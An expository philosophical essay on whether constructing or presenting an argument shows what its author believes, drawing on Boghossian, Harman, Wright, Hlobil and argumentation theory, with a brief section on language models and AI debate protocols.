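# Whether generating an argument reveals the arguer's beliefs

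## What are an argument, an inference and a belief?

An argument is a set of propositions made up of a conclusion and the premises meant to support it. People commonly treat an argument as evidence of what the arguer believes. Someone who argues that the streets are wet, for example, presumably thinks they are. But a person can build a good argument for a conclusion without believing it, or believe it for reasons that don't appear in the argument. Philosophers have long discussed both cases. Computer programs now write arguments on request, and it is unclear whether they have any beliefs for those arguments to reveal.

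Suppose that a car skidded at dawn, and that a quarrel over who should pay for the damage turns on whether the streets are wet. A law student writes an argument about it for a class exercise, in which her teacher has told her to take the driver's side. The driver's lawyer writes one for a fee. A language model, a computer program that produces text, writes one after somebody types in a request for the driver's case. All three texts run the same:

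1. It rained last night.
2. If it rained, the streets are wet.
3. So the streets are wet.

The words are identical, so any difference in what each text shows about its author has to come from what the reader knows about how it was written. The student might as easily have drawn the other side. The lawyer may have taken the case because he believed the driver, or because the driver could pay. Another user could have asked the model for the opposite argument and received it. An assigned position, meaning one that somebody told the arguer to defend, looks like a poorer guide to belief than one the arguer picked. It is hard to say how much poorer until it is clear what believing, inferring and arguing involve.

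### Arguments and validity

The philosopher Paul Boghossian, who gave the rain example, treats an argument in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (2018) as just a set of propositions, some labelled premises and at least one labelled the conclusion. (A proposition is what a sentence expresses, and sentences in two languages can express the same one.) This definition doesn't mention a thinker. *The Concept of an Argument* points out that one can consider an argument for a policy even if nobody has ever used that argument.

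In everyday English, "argument" can also mean the activity of arguing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) uses "argumentation" for the activity, which may be heated or persuasive, and "argument" for its product, which may be valid or invalid. In those terms, the student, the lawyer and the model produced the same argument on three occasions. The argument itself has no author, so questions about belief are about the occasions on which someone produced it.

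An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. *Validity*, a beginners' logic tutorial from the University of Hong Kong (HKU), gives a more exact definition: no logically possible situation makes all the premises true and the conclusion false. The rain argument is valid, and so is this one: all pigs can fly; anything that can fly can swim; so all pigs can swim. Both premises are false, but if they were true, the conclusion would have to be true as well. An argument can also be invalid even though its prem

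ises and conclusion are true. "Paris is the capital of France, so Rome is the capital of Italy" is invalid because Italy could move its capital while Paris remained the capital of France. Philosophers call a valid argument with true premises sound. A reader can check whether the rain argument is valid without knowing the weather or who wrote the argument, but has to find out about the weather to check whether it is sound.

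Most arguments outside mathematics are not meant to guarantee their conclusions. An inductive argument goes from observed cases to unobserved ones. For example, the sun has risen in the east every day so far, so it will tomorrow. An abductive argument goes from facts to what would best explain them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a prosecutor's closing speech, which presents the defendant's guilt as the most likely explanation of the evidence. In both kinds, the premises can be true and the conclusion false. "Support" therefore covers more than validity, and an arguer can think premises support a conclusion without thinking they guarantee it.

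### Belief and degrees of belief

Philosophers use "belief" to mean the attitude a person has when they take something to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) stresses how ordinary most beliefs are. People believe that they have heads and that there is a coffee mug on the desk, and they still believe these things when they are thinking about something else. The word doesn't imply doubt here, though it sometimes does in conversation.

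According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, believing a claim also typically disposes a person to act as if it were true. In the first version of the rain story in Boghossian's *What is inference?* (2012), the thinker wakes, recalls the rain, concludes that the streets are wet and chooses footwear to suit. An observer can therefore use a person's conduct, as well as her text, as evidence of what she believes. If the student finishes her exercise and goes out in canvas shoes, that is some evidence that she doesn't believe what she wrote, though she may not mind wet feet or may have no other shoes. Philosophers disagree about whether belief consists in such dispositions or in an inner representation that underlies them, and the dispute becomes more important when the arguer is a machine.

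A person who considers a proposition can believe it, disbelieve it (that is, believe its negation) or withhold judgement. Many philosophers find this too coarse and add degrees of belief, also called credences, which run from 0 for certainty that a proposition is false to 1 for certainty that it is true. Jackson, in *The Cognitive Science of Credence*, explains the traditional way of measuring them with a bet that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow and nothing if it does not. Someone who would pay at most 80 cents for the bet has a credence of 0.8 in rain. Jackson repeats a counterexample to this measure from Eriksson and Hájek, in which a Zen monk is quite sure which mountain stands across the valley but is indifferent among all outcomes, and so has no price at which he would bet.

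Degrees of belief matter to the rain argument because its three lines don't show them. Suppose a person has a credence of 0.9 that it rained, and a credence of 0.9 that the streets are wet given that it rained. If her credences are coherent, her credence that it rained and the streets are wet is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. She can add at most 0.1 for the possibility that the streets are wet without rain, so her total credence in wet streets is between 0.81 and 0.91. Another person with 0.6 in place of each 0.9 could coherently have a credence as low as 0.36 in wet streets and still write the same three lines.

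On some views, full belief requires more than a high credence. A person holding one ticket in a large fair lottery may have a credence of 0.9999 that it will lose and still regard the matter as open. Philosophers also distinguish belief from acceptance, a decision to stop inquiring and proceed as though the matter were settled, which can have similar effects on action. Van Fraassen has argued that scientists often accept a theory as a basis for their work without thinking it literally true. A lawyer may well accept a client's account in the same way, and if so, even the hours he spends preparing the case are weak evidence that he believes it.

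### Inference and supposition

Boghossian writes that an inference is "a movement of thought". The thinker starts with some beliefs and because of them forms a new belief, gives up an old one, becomes more or less confident, or comes to hold an existing belief on a different basis. Someone who remembers last night's rain and concludes that the streets are wet has formed a new belief. If she then looks out and finds the streets dry, she may infer that it did not rain after all and give up her original belief. The argument, including the link between rain and wet streets, is the same in both cases, but she adds a belief in the first and gives one up in the second.

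An argument can stay in a book for centuries, whereas an inference happens in someone at a particular time. Inference also requires more than having thoughts in the right order, since a person can make one judgement after another without inferring the second from the first. What more it requires is disputed.

An inference results in an inferential belief, which the thinker holds because of other beliefs. Basing is the relation between a belief and the reasons for which the thinker actually holds it. A person can have a reason for a belief without holding the belief for that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* reports that philosophers most often explain basing by causation. On this view, a belief is based on a reason if the reason produces or sustains the belief in an appropriate way.

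People also reason from things they do not believe. *Four Approaches to Supposition* (Eva, Shear and Fitelson, 2022) describes suppositions as propositions that a person provisionally accepts for the sake of argument, temporarily adjusting her other opinions to fit. How she adjusts them depends on how she supposes, as an example adapted from Ernest Adams shows. If we suppose that Oswald *didn't* shoot Kennedy, we conclude that somebody else did, because Kennedy was certainly shot. If we suppose instead that Oswald *hadn't* shot him, we conclude that Kennedy would have left Dallas unharmed. In the first case we consider what we would conclude on learning that the supposition was true, and in the second we consider how things would have gone had it been true.

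Reasoning from a supposition can look very much like reasoning from a belief. Levi (2010), in *Introduction*, observes that a clear-headed person keeps what she fully believes apart from what she supposes, but can use either to sort other propositions into true, false and undecided. A student who thinks the night was dry can suppose that it rained, work out that the streets would then be wet, and write down each step. If she leaves out the word "suppose", her argument will read the same as one written by someone who believed every line.

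### What an argument might reveal

An observer who reads the rain argument might hope to learn any of the following about its author:

- that the author believes the conclusion;
- that the author believes the premises;
- that the author believes the premises support the conclusion;
- that the author holds the conclusion for the reason the premises give.

All four are present in the most deliberate kind of reasoning, which Boghossian calls fully explicit reasoning. In his model, the thinker judges the premises true, takes them to support the conclusion, and believes the conclusion for that reason. Working out a proof is one of his examples. If someone who had just reasoned this way wrote down her argument, it would accurately record what she believed and why. But people in quite different states of mind can produce the same argument.

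The student may have slept soundly and have no view about the rain or the streets. To do the exercise with any understanding, she only needs to see that the premises support the conclusion. The lawyer may have heard that a water main burst under a clear sky, in which case he believes the conclusion but disbelieves a premise. Or he may believe the premises and see that they support the conclusion, but believe the conclusion because he soaked his shoes walking to work before he heard any weather report.

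Keith Lehrer devised a stranger case of this last sort, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. A lawyer's client has apparently committed seven murders, and everybody assumes that he committed an eighth. The lawyer has absolute faith in fortune-telling cards, and he believes the client is innocent of the eighth because of them. He then goes back over the evidence, finds a complicated line of reasoning that establishes the client's innocence, and sees that it does. But the crimes are so grisly, and he wants so strongly to think the killer has been caught, that the reasoning alone could never have convinced him, and he holds the belief only because of the cards. Lehrer thought the lawyer could still know through the good reasoning that the client was innocent, and he offered the case against the view that what a belief is based on depends on what causes it. Alvin Goldman replied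 that if the cards alone fix the belief, the lawyer neither knows that the client is innocent nor is justified in believing it. On either view, if the lawyer wrote a brief setting out the evidence, it would be sincere and correct, but a reader would learn nothing from it about the cards.

Only some of these four things imply others. Anyone who believes the conclusion because of the premises must believe both the conclusion and the premises, so an observer who could establish that this was the author's reason could also infer those beliefs. Believing the conclusion doesn't imply any of the other three. Even someone who believes both premises and sees what they support may not come to believe that the streets are wet. If she sees that they are dry, she may give up a premise instead.

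Whether the conclusion is true depends on the streets, not on what the author believes. If a water main burst and no rain fell, the argument is valid and its conclusion is true, but its first premise is false. A lawyer who believed every line would then have been wrong about the rain, and a student who believed none of them would still have written a true conclusion. An observer can sometimes infer that the conclusion is probably true from the author's belief in it, but this requires separate evidence that the author was well placed to know. Someone writing in a windowless classroom has little way of knowing whether the streets are wet.

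### Language models as arguers

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next word, or part of a word, is in a given text. To write, it selects one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and computes again. The probabilities depend on a vast set of numbers in the model. Developers set these numbers by training the model on an enormous amount of text, and then usually train it further to follow instructions. The prompt is the text a user supplies. The context is everything the model has to work from at a given moment: the prompt, any standing instructions from the company that runs it, the earlier conversation and the part of the reply already written.

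This is why the same model can write for either side. Its training text contains cases for and against many claims, and the user's request is part of the context. A request to argue that the streets are wet makes a different continuation probable than a request to argue that they are dry, but the stored numbers stay the same. The student's opinion of the weather need not change either when her teacher swaps the sides. But the student has an opinion, or could form one by going outside, whereas it is an open question whether a model can have one. Boghossian, writing before today's models, excluded machines from inference in his sense on the ground that nobody holds them responsible for their reasoning.

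Researchers have designed procedures that use this ability to argue on demand. In a debate protocol, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question before a judge who knows less than they do. In consultancy, one AI system argues for one answer to a judge who can question it. If the question is whether the streets are wet and the judge cannot go and look, one debater will argue that they are wet and the other that they are not, so one of them will be arguing for something false.

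## How does constructing a valid argument differ from believing its conclusion?

A debater who has to defend the false answer can still give a valid argument for it. Validity is easy to confuse with a reason to believe the conclusion, partly because logicians call patterns of valid argument "rules of inference", which makes them sound like instructions about what to believe.

### Logic and changes of belief

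The rain argument follows the best known of these patterns, modus ponens: p; if p then q; so q. The pattern holds for every p and q. In *Logic and Reasoning*, Harman (1984) argued that there is no equally dependable rule for belief. He wrote that reasoning "is not argument or proof". He used "reasoning" to mean the process of changing one's views, which includes dropping beliefs as well as adding them.

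A woman who remembers the rain and then sees dry streets can still recite the rain argument. Because the argument is valid, dry streets mean that at least one premise is false, but she can't tell which from the argument alone. She may decide that she dreamed the rain, or that the wind has since dried the road and so rain in the night doesn't guarantee wet streets in the morning. If she is at a high window without her glasses, she may reasonably keep both premises and doubt her eyes. Harman's point is that the right choice depends on her other beliefs, which have nothing to do with modus ponens.

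The same goes for degrees of belief. Suppose she looks out of the window and her credence in wet streets becomes 0.1. If her credences are coherent, her credence in rain multiplied by her credence in wet streets given rain cannot exceed 0.1, so at least one of them must be about 0.32 or lower. For example, her credence could be 0.9 in rain and 0.1 in wet streets given rain, or the other way round.

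Even when a valid argument has an acceptable conclusion, there may be no point in believing it. From the premise that it rained last night, it follows that it rained last night or Napoleon was Dutch, and endless other conclusions follow in the same way. Harman thought it irrational to clutter a finite memory with them. He allowed that people implicitly believe countless obvious consequences of their explicit beliefs, such as that 10,002 + 1 = 10,003, without storing each one. Anyone with a little training could therefore write many valid arguments from premises she believes while adding few explicit beliefs.

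Harman thought the rule against holding inconsistent beliefs also has exceptions. Someone who meets a paradox may find every premise convincing and the conclusion absurd, but have no time to work out what has gone wrong. Harman's advice is to put up with the contradiction and keep it isolated. This person can see that the argument is valid, believe its premises and still reject its conclusion without being foolish.

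Arguments can still be useful to someone deciding what to believe. Harman suspected that they help by making a person's view more coherent, since an argument can explain why its conclusion is true. A flagpole seems to be a counterexample, because one can calculate its height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, and believe the result, though the shadow doesn't cause the pole to be that tall. He answered that the calculation explains why it is *true* that the pole is that tall, not what caused it to be. He built a longer theory of logic's role in reasoning on this idea, but reported that the theory had failed. He still felt, "perhaps irrationally", that logic must have some special role.

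### Arguing from what one does not believe

William Knorpp has objected to Harman that not all reasoning is belief revision. Someone who works through the rain argument to see whether it is valid is reasoning in the ordinary sense of the word, but her opinion of the weather may not change. Wright (2013) similarly observes in *Comment on Paul Boghossian, "What is inference"* that people infer from suppositions, and even from propositions they think are false, perhaps hoping to find a consequence that exposes the falsehood.

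Mathematicians routinely construct valid arguments whose conclusions they don't believe. In a proof by reductio ad absurdum, the arguer supposes the opposite of what she wants to prove and derives an absurdity. To prove that there is no greatest prime number, she supposes that there is one, multiplies together all the primes up to and including it, and adds 1. Dividing the result by any of those primes leaves a remainder of 1, so any prime that does divide it must be larger than the supposed greatest. She then rejects the supposition. She fully understood the consequences she was deriving from it, even though she may have been certain from the start that it was false.

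In a conditional proof, the arguer supposes one thing, derives another, and concludes only that if the first is true, so is the second. The student with no view about the weather can suppose that it rained. If she also accepts that nothing covered the streets and that they haven't had time to dry, she can derive that they are wet and conclude that if it rained, the streets are wet. She has now established the second line of the rain argument but still has no view about whether it rained or whether the streets are wet.

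Wright points out that although the student has dropped the supposition that it rained, her conclusion still depends on her judgement that wet streets follow from it. So an arguer who doesn't believe her premises may still sincerely believe that one thing follows from another. To cover such cases, Wright widens the notion of inference from believing to accepting, and counts a supposition as something a person accepts within a limited context. In the narrower sense, where inferring means changing what one believes, the student derives wet streets from rain but doesn't infer that the streets are wet.

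Knorpp's objection counts more against Harman's use of the word "reasoning" than against his distinction. If people can argue carefully to a conclusion they are about to reject, valid argument and belief differ even more than the dry streets case suggests.

### The taking condition

When a person comes to believe a conclusion because of some premises, one belief causes another, but something more must also happen. Boghossian (2019), in *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility*, describes a depressive who, whenever he thinks that he is having so much fun, goes on to think that there is so much suffering in the world. The content of the first thought helps cause the second, but he hasn't concluded from his fun that there is suffering. Boghossian's explanation is that the depressive doesn't *take* his fun to be evidence of suffering. The fact that fun is poor evidence of suffering wouldn't explain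 it, because people draw conclusions from poor evidence every day.

He turned this into a general requirement, which he calls the taking condition. To infer, a person must take her premises to support her conclusion and draw the conclusion because of that. The woman who remembers the rain must regard it as supporting the conclusion that the streets are wet, and this must be part of why she comes to believe it.

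Boghossian wants an account of inference to explain three features, which he calls basing, quality and responsibility. By inferring, a thinker makes the premises her reason for believing the conclusion. Other people can then judge whether it is a good reason and hold her responsible for how well she reasoned. He thinks holding her responsible makes sense only if inferring is something she does and could have done differently. A written argument can also be good or bad, but its premises aren't anyone's reason for believing its conclusion until someone reasons from them.

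Boghossian uses an example from arithmetic to separate argument from inference. According to Fermat's last theorem, two positive cubes never add up to a cube, and the same is true of every higher power. Mathematicians took more than three centuries to prove it. Boghossian takes the theorem to follow from the Peano axioms, which are basic assumptions of arithmetic. If it does, anyone who writes down the axioms, then "so", then the theorem has produced a valid argument. But he thinks no ordinary person could *infer* the theorem directly from the axioms, because without the long proof in between she could not take the axioms to support it.

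McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, reply that this explains one impossibility with another. It is just as puzzling that nobody can directly take the axioms to support the theorem, and whatever explains that may also explain why nobody can make the inference. They seem right that the example doesn't establish the condition, but it is still a clear case in which a person could produce a valid argument and be unable to infer its conclusion from its premises.

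### Carroll's regress

The taking condition faces a difficulty that goes back to Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise. As Harman retells it, the Tortoise accepts two premises but refuses to accept a conclusion that follows from them. In the rain argument, he would accept that it rained and that if it rained the streets are wet, but not that the streets are wet. Achilles protests that if both premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise accepts this as a third premise and still refuses the conclusion. Achilles then says that if all three premises are true, the conclusion must be true, which the Tortoise accepts as a fourth premise, and they can continue like this forever. Every argument Achilles constructs is valid, and the Tortoise accepts every premise, but the Tortoise never comes to believe the conclusion.

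Harman accepts that a thinker needs a readiness to draw conclusions as well as premises to draw them from. Another premise can't provide this readiness. He adds that the point has no special connection with logic, because drawing any conclusion requires the same readiness.

Taking seems to be one more thing for the Tortoise to accept. Suppose the woman accepts that it rained and takes this to support wet streets. To reach her conclusion, she seems to need a further inference, from "rain supports wet streets" and "it rained" to "the streets are wet". By the taking condition, this inference requires its own taking, which requires another inference, and so on. Boghossian calls this the egress regress, because it concerns how a thinker gets from the taking to the conclusion. There is also an ingress regress, which concerns how she arrives at the taking in the first place. If she inferred that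 rain supports wet streets, that inference required an earlier taking.

Boghossian used to think these problems couldn't be solved, but by 2018 he had a brief answer to each. He suggests that the most basic takings come from intuition. A thinker simply has a vivid impression that whenever premises of the modus ponens form are true, the conclusion must be true too. To explain how the thinker gets from the taking to the conclusion, he compares the thinker to a tennis player who intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to his left and a forehand if it comes to his right. This general intention controls the player's strokes, and he doesn't have to reason from it to each shot.

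Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, doubts that Boghossian's tennis player shows a general state guiding a thinker without an inference. The player prepares a backhand only because he believes that this ball is coming to his left. His general intention and this belief together produce a new intention, to hit a backhand now, and that step has the form of an inference even though he has no time to think it through. Smithies doesn't claim to have proved that guidance without inference is impossible, but he thinks Boghossian has yet to find a plausible example.

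Wright argues that we should give up the taking condition. If what the woman takes to be true is general and covers every modus ponens step, she has to recognise that the step from rain to wet streets is one of them, and recognising this is itself an inference. If it is specific to rain and wet streets, she would have to get it from something general, again by inference, because people can make an unlimited number of new inferences of the same form. The only way out he sees is to allow that some states guide a thinker's next step without any further taking. But if thinking can sometimes work like that, he sees no reason to deny that ordinary inference does.

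Wright's Simple Proposal is that a person infers a conclusion from some premises when she accepts the premises, moves to accept the conclusion, and does so for the reason that she accepts the premises. Desires must not be among her reasons, so someone who comes to believe in God because it is the safer bet, as in Pascal's wager, hasn't inferred that God exists. Wright compares inference to the action of a woman who wants a beer, believes there is some in the fridge and heads for the kitchen. Her desire and her belief explain why she goes. She doesn't also need to think about whether they give her a good reason to go, and a smart dog can act for reasons without having any concept of a reason. Wright admits that he has no account of what makes something a person's actual reason. He also finds it hard to say what makes people's premises their reasons when they habitually reason in invalid patterns.

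### Inferring without a view about support

Critics also object that the taking condition is too demanding. If taking is a kind of belief, everyone who infers needs a concept of support, such as the concept of a reason or of probability. McHugh and Way doubt that children and animals have one. Smithies imagines a toddler who hears the front door open and says "Dada!" She seems to know that her father is home, and it is hard to see how she could know it except by inference, but she presumably has no concept of evidence. Adults can also infer without reflection. Someone might go to bed wondering how a friend will react to a forecast of rain, and wake up knowing that the friend will cancel their bike ride.

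Boghossian answers that people often take their premises to support a conclusion only tacitly. People learning to use a phone follow the instructions deliberately at first, and later use it while thinking about other things. Their grasp of the instructions still guides them, and they try to recall them when something goes wrong. He thinks children probably acquire a general notion of one thing following from another at about three or four, when they learn to distinguish appearance from reality. If a belief simply comes to somebody, he prefers to call it an intuition, which has causes but no premises.

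Smithies replies that the sleeper knows about the bike ride only if his earlier beliefs about the friend and the forecast were knowledge. If those beliefs merely caused an intuition, it is hard to see why they would need to be knowledge. He grants that reflective adults usually have a tacit belief that their premises support their conclusions. But he thinks people may sometimes hold that belief because they find themselves ready to draw the conclusion when they suppose the premises, rather than the reverse.

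This leaves the argument from responsibility, which matters most to Boghossian. Smithies points out that people also hold one another responsible for beliefs they get directly from perception. A person who ignores what is in front of her eyes may be at fault, yet Boghossian doesn't require taking for perceptual beliefs. So responsibility doesn't show that inference requires taking, unless inference and perception differ in some further way.

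The dispute affects how closely a written argument can match the thinking behind it. Boghossian introduced the rain example in 2012 with a thinker who judges both that it rained and that if it rained, the streets are wet. His 2018 version lists only the belief that it rained, followed by the new belief that the streets are wet. If his critics are right, the shorter list might be complete. A person who made that inference and then wrote down the usual three lines would have included a premise that had never crossed her mind, so her argument would be good but would not accurately record how she came to her belief.

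### Disowning an inference

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed something absurd about saying "It is raining, but I don't believe it is", even though both parts could be true. Hlobil's *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference* describes a similar absurdity in reasoning. An example is saying, "It rained last night; therefore, the streets are wet. But that isn't a good inference." Hlobil holds that drawing an inference while judging it to be bad is either impossible or seriously irrational. He limits this claim to fairly simple inferences. At the end of a long chain, a person may sensibly suspect that she made a mistake somewhere, as long as she can't identify the bad step.

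The speaker seems to contradict herself, but it is hard to say what she contradicts. Her premise and conclusion are about the weather and the streets, not the quality of her inference. The inference itself is an action, which doesn't seem to have any content for her to deny. The taking condition could explain the apparent contradiction, because it implies that she takes the rain to support the conclusion, which she then denies.

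Hlobil doubts that Boghossian can use this explanation. In 2012 Boghossian explained taking as following a rule, and held that rule-following cannot be analysed further. But it is just as odd to follow a rule of reasoning while believing that the rule is incorrect, so his account leaves a similar puzzle unexplained. McHugh and Way think the explanation is unnecessary. Drawing a conclusion that one judges to be unsupported may simply be irrational, like believing something while thinking there is no reason to believe it. We shouldn't explain the irrationality of such a belief by saying that every belief comes with a second belief that there is a reason for it, since the second belief would need a third, and so on.

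McHugh and Way accept only something weaker than the taking condition. On their view, a thinker who makes an inference treats her premises as if they supported her conclusion, and she would be irrational to deny that they do, or even to withhold judgement about it. She can treat them this way without having a view about whether they support it.

The absurdity disappears if the speaker is only presenting an argument. The law student can read out the argument for the driver, "so" included, and then tell her friends it is a bad one. A logic teacher does much the same when she puts a fallacy on the board. Neither is irrational, because neither has drawn the conclusion. Boghossian suggests that words such as "so" and "therefore" signal that a thinker takes her conclusion to be justified by her premises. This may be true of someone thinking aloud, but people also use these words to present arguments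 they don't accept.

### What a belief rests on

Lehrer's superstitious lawyer sees that the evidence establishes his client's innocence of the eighth murder, but only his faith in the cards keeps him believing it. On a causal account of basing, his belief therefore rests on the cards. Doxastic accounts appeal instead to the thinker's opinion of her reasons. On a simple version, a belief rests on a reason if the thinker judges it to be a good reason for that belief. The lawyer thinks this about the evidence, so a doxastic account can agree with Lehrer that he knows through the evidence that his client is innocent. But a thinker could then base an old prejudice on a good argument just by noticing that the argument supports it. Suppose a man believes out of spite that his neighbour steals, and later hears evidence of it that he recognises as good. On the simple version, his belief now rests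 on the evidence, even if he would have gone on believing it without that evidence.

Causal accounts also face a difficulty, because a belief can cause another without being the reason for it. Smithies quotes an example from the philosopher John Turri. Because of a malfunction in Wilt's brain, his belief that the lettuce has wilted directly causes him to believe that the Patriots will win twelve games this season. The state of the lettuce isn't his reason for expecting twelve wins. A causal account must therefore specify the right kind of cause, and philosophers don't agree on what that is.

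The taking condition requires a thinker to take the premises to support the conclusion and to believe the conclusion as a result, but the difficulty remains. In Smithies's version of the story, the depressive does take the fact that he is having fun to support the conclusion that there is suffering in the world. By mere association, this makes him believe that he is the King of Spain, which is not an inference. If the same kind of association had instead made him believe that there is suffering, he still wouldn't have inferred it, even though he would have met both requirements.

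Kevin Wallbridge has replied to Lehrer that the case of the lawyer is ambiguous. The lawyer believes that the client is innocent and also that the evidence establishes the client's innocence, and these two beliefs are easy to confuse. His work on the evidence produced the second belief, and he might well keep it if he lost his faith in the cards. Someone who thinks that the lawyer knows something through good reasoning may have the second belief in mind. A defender of the causal account can agree and still say that the first belief rests on the cards. If the beliefs are separated this way, the case is no reason to give up that account.

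People may also keep a belief after forgetting where it came from. Boghossian argues that a belief keeps its original basis, even if the thinker forgets it, unless she explicitly reconsiders the matter. Part of his reasoning is that a mathematician can't keep every step of a long proof in mind, so her memory has to preserve the earlier results along with her grounds for them. Suppose someone steps in a puddle in the morning, concludes that the streets are wet, and has forgotten the puddle by evening. When a friend asks how she knows the streets are wet, she recalls that it rained and argues from that. If Boghossian is right, her belief still rests on the puddle unless the question made her think the matter through again, so she may sincerely give a good argument and be wrong about why she believes its conclusion.

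Wright thinks the reasons people offer are very good evidence of their actual reasons, and in many cases decisive. But he denies that offering a reason makes it the actual one. Smithies notes that social psychologists have found many cases in which people confabulate reasons or rationalise after the event.

### Who could have written the argument

Each person in the table could write the rain argument word for word.

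| Author | Premises | That they support the conclusion | Conclusion | What the belief in the conclusion rests on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman who remembers the rain and infers | Believes them | Believes it, or only treats them as support | Believes it | The premises |
| Lawyer who soaked his shoes before hearing about the rain | Believes them | Believes it | Believes it | His wet shoes |
| Lawyer who heard that a water main burst under a clear sky | Disbelieves the first | Believes it | Believes it | The burst main |
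| Woman who sees dry streets | Gives up at least one | Believes it | Disbelieves it | (no such belief) |
| Student doing an exercise | Supposes them | Believes it | No view | (no such belief) |
| Clerk who copies the argument without reading it | No view | No view | No view | (no such belief) |

A clerk who copies out an argument shows only that he can reproduce the words. Someone who is given only a conclusion and must find premises for it shows more, because she needs some way of telling which premises would support it. If the argument is three short lines, she might find them by luck or remember them from a textbook. Luck is a much less likely explanation of a long valid argument that she had nowhere to copy from. But she could construct even a long argument by treating each step as support for the next, perhaps while supposing premises she thinks are false and having no opinion about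 what supports what. Constructing a valid argument therefore shows at least an ability to follow what supports what, and people have that ability whether or not they believe the conclusion.

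## Does putting forward an argument commit the speaker to believing it?

Most arguments an observer encounters are attempts to persuade an audience, and audiences normally expect the speaker to believe what she tells them. But a clerk who copies out an argument, or a student who works one out in her notebook, hasn't presented it to anyone.

### Sincere arguing

Suppose a witness says, "It rained last night, so the streets are wet, but I don't believe the streets are wet." She sounds just as absurd as Hlobil's speaker, who called her own inference bad, even though the witness doesn't criticize her inference and only denies believing its conclusion. Moore explained such remarks by saying that anyone who asserts something implies that she believes it. When the witness says "so the streets are wet," she asserts that they are wet, so she implies that she believes it and then denies believing it.

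In *Speech Acts in Argumentative Discussions* (1984), the Dutch argumentation theorists Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst treated putting forward an argument as a speech act, something a person does by speaking, such as promising or apologising. Speech act theorists distinguish what makes an utterance a promise from what makes the promise sincere. For arguing in favour of an opinion, the first requirement is that advancing the premises counts as an attempt to justify the opinion to the listener's satisfaction, as the philosopher Robert Pinto quotes it in van Benthem, van Eemeren and colleagues' *Logic and Argumentation* (1996). To argue sincerely, the speaker must believe that the opinion and the premises are acceptable, and that the premises justify the opinion.

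These conditions don't require her to hold the opinion *because of* the premises. Lehrer's lawyer, who holds his opinion because of his faith in the cards, could meet all of them while arguing from the evidence.

The conditions also don't guarantee that arguers are sincere. A man who promises to repay a loan without intending to has still made a promise, which is why the lender can complain when he breaks it. Someone who argues for a conclusion she disbelieves has also still argued for it. The witness's absurd remark doesn't show that arguers are sincere either. A liar who wanted a jury to think the streets were wet would also avoid that remark, because it would give him away. Its absurdity suggests that people who argue in earnest present themselves as believing their conclusions, which a liar does too.

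Van Eemeren and Grootendorst did not want their theory to depend on psychology. When they wrote of a listener accepting an opinion, they meant only that the listener agrees to it in the discussion. In later work they called the sincerity conditions "responsibility conditions", which emphasizes what an arguer has to answer for.

### Commitments

In his book *Fallacies* (1970), the logician Charles Hamblin worked out a way to describe a discussion without mentioning anyone's beliefs. Each speaker has a commitment store, a public list of the statements she has to stand by. She adds a statement to her store by asserting it or by agreeing to it when the other side asserts it, and removes it by withdrawing it. Hamblin made clear that a speaker need not believe what is in her store.

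Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe developed this approach in *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995). They distinguished assertions, which a speaker has to defend if challenged, from concessions, which the other side can use as premises but the speaker doesn't have to prove.

Suppose the driver's lawyer is arguing with a lawyer for the other side, and the two keep track of their commitments.

| What happens | The driver's lawyer is committed to | The opposing lawyer is committed to |
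|---|---|---|
| The driver's lawyer asserts that the streets were wet | Wet streets | Nothing |
| The opposing lawyer asks why he should accept this | Wet streets | Nothing |
| The driver's lawyer answers that it rained, and that if it rained, the streets were wet | Wet streets; rain; if rain, then wet streets | Nothing |
| The opposing lawyer concedes the link between rain and wet streets, but asserts that the night was dry and produces a weather report | Wet streets; rain; if rain, then wet streets | If rain, then wet streets; a dry night |
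| The driver's lawyer withdraws the claim that it rained | Wet streets; if rain, then wet streets | If rain, then wet streets; a dry night |
| The driver's lawyer asserts that a water main burst and flooded the road | Wet streets; if rain, then wet streets; a burst main | If rain, then wet streets; a dry night |

When the driver's lawyer withdraws his claim that it rained, he is still committed to the claim that the streets were wet, but he has no support for it until he thinks of the water main. If he had not thought of that, he would have had to withdraw the claim about the streets too.

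None of this shows what he believed, because his commitments change in the same way whatever his beliefs are. He may have believed that it rained until he saw the weather report. He may still believe it, because he thinks the rain gauge was on the wrong side of town, and have given up the point because he couldn't win it. He may never have had a view about the weather. Or he may have known about the water main all along and mentioned rain first because he thought it would be easier to prove.

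Commitments can also explain why the witness's remark is absurd. In ordinary conversation, saying "I don't believe it" is a way of declining to stand by a statement. The witness commits herself to the claim that the streets are wet and immediately withdraws that commitment, so her listener can't tell what she is prepared to defend. This explanation works whatever she believes, so the absurdity supports the sincerity conditions less than it first appears to.

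The sincerity conditions also seem too strict for some open arguments. An atheist might argue from a passage of scripture that a believer ought to give more to the poor. She doesn't believe the passage has any authority, and the believer knows this. She is using his commitments, and if he can't answer her, he has to give more or change his mind about scripture. In their survey for van Benthem and colleagues, van Eemeren and Grootendorst describe a formal version of this in which a person defends a thesis using the opponent's concessions. She wins if the opponent has nothing left to say except something he attacked earlier.

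Walton and Krabbe spent much of their book on how easily speakers should be able to withdraw commitments. If a speaker can drop any commitment as soon as it becomes awkward, no argument can force him to accept its conclusion, but if he can never drop one, he would be foolish to concede anything. Walton and Krabbe described a strict kind of discussion and a more permissive one, which suggests that the right rule depends on the purpose of the discussion.

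### Invitations to infer

A list of commitments leaves out what an arguer hopes will happen in the listener's mind. To account for this, Pinto describes arguments as "invitations to inference". In his chapter for van Benthem and colleagues, he imagines a listener who can't follow a complicated argument but is so tired by its length, and so charmed by the arguer, that she stops resisting the conclusion. The argument has caused her to agree, but Pinto denies that it has persuaded her, because she hasn't drawn the conclusion from the premises.

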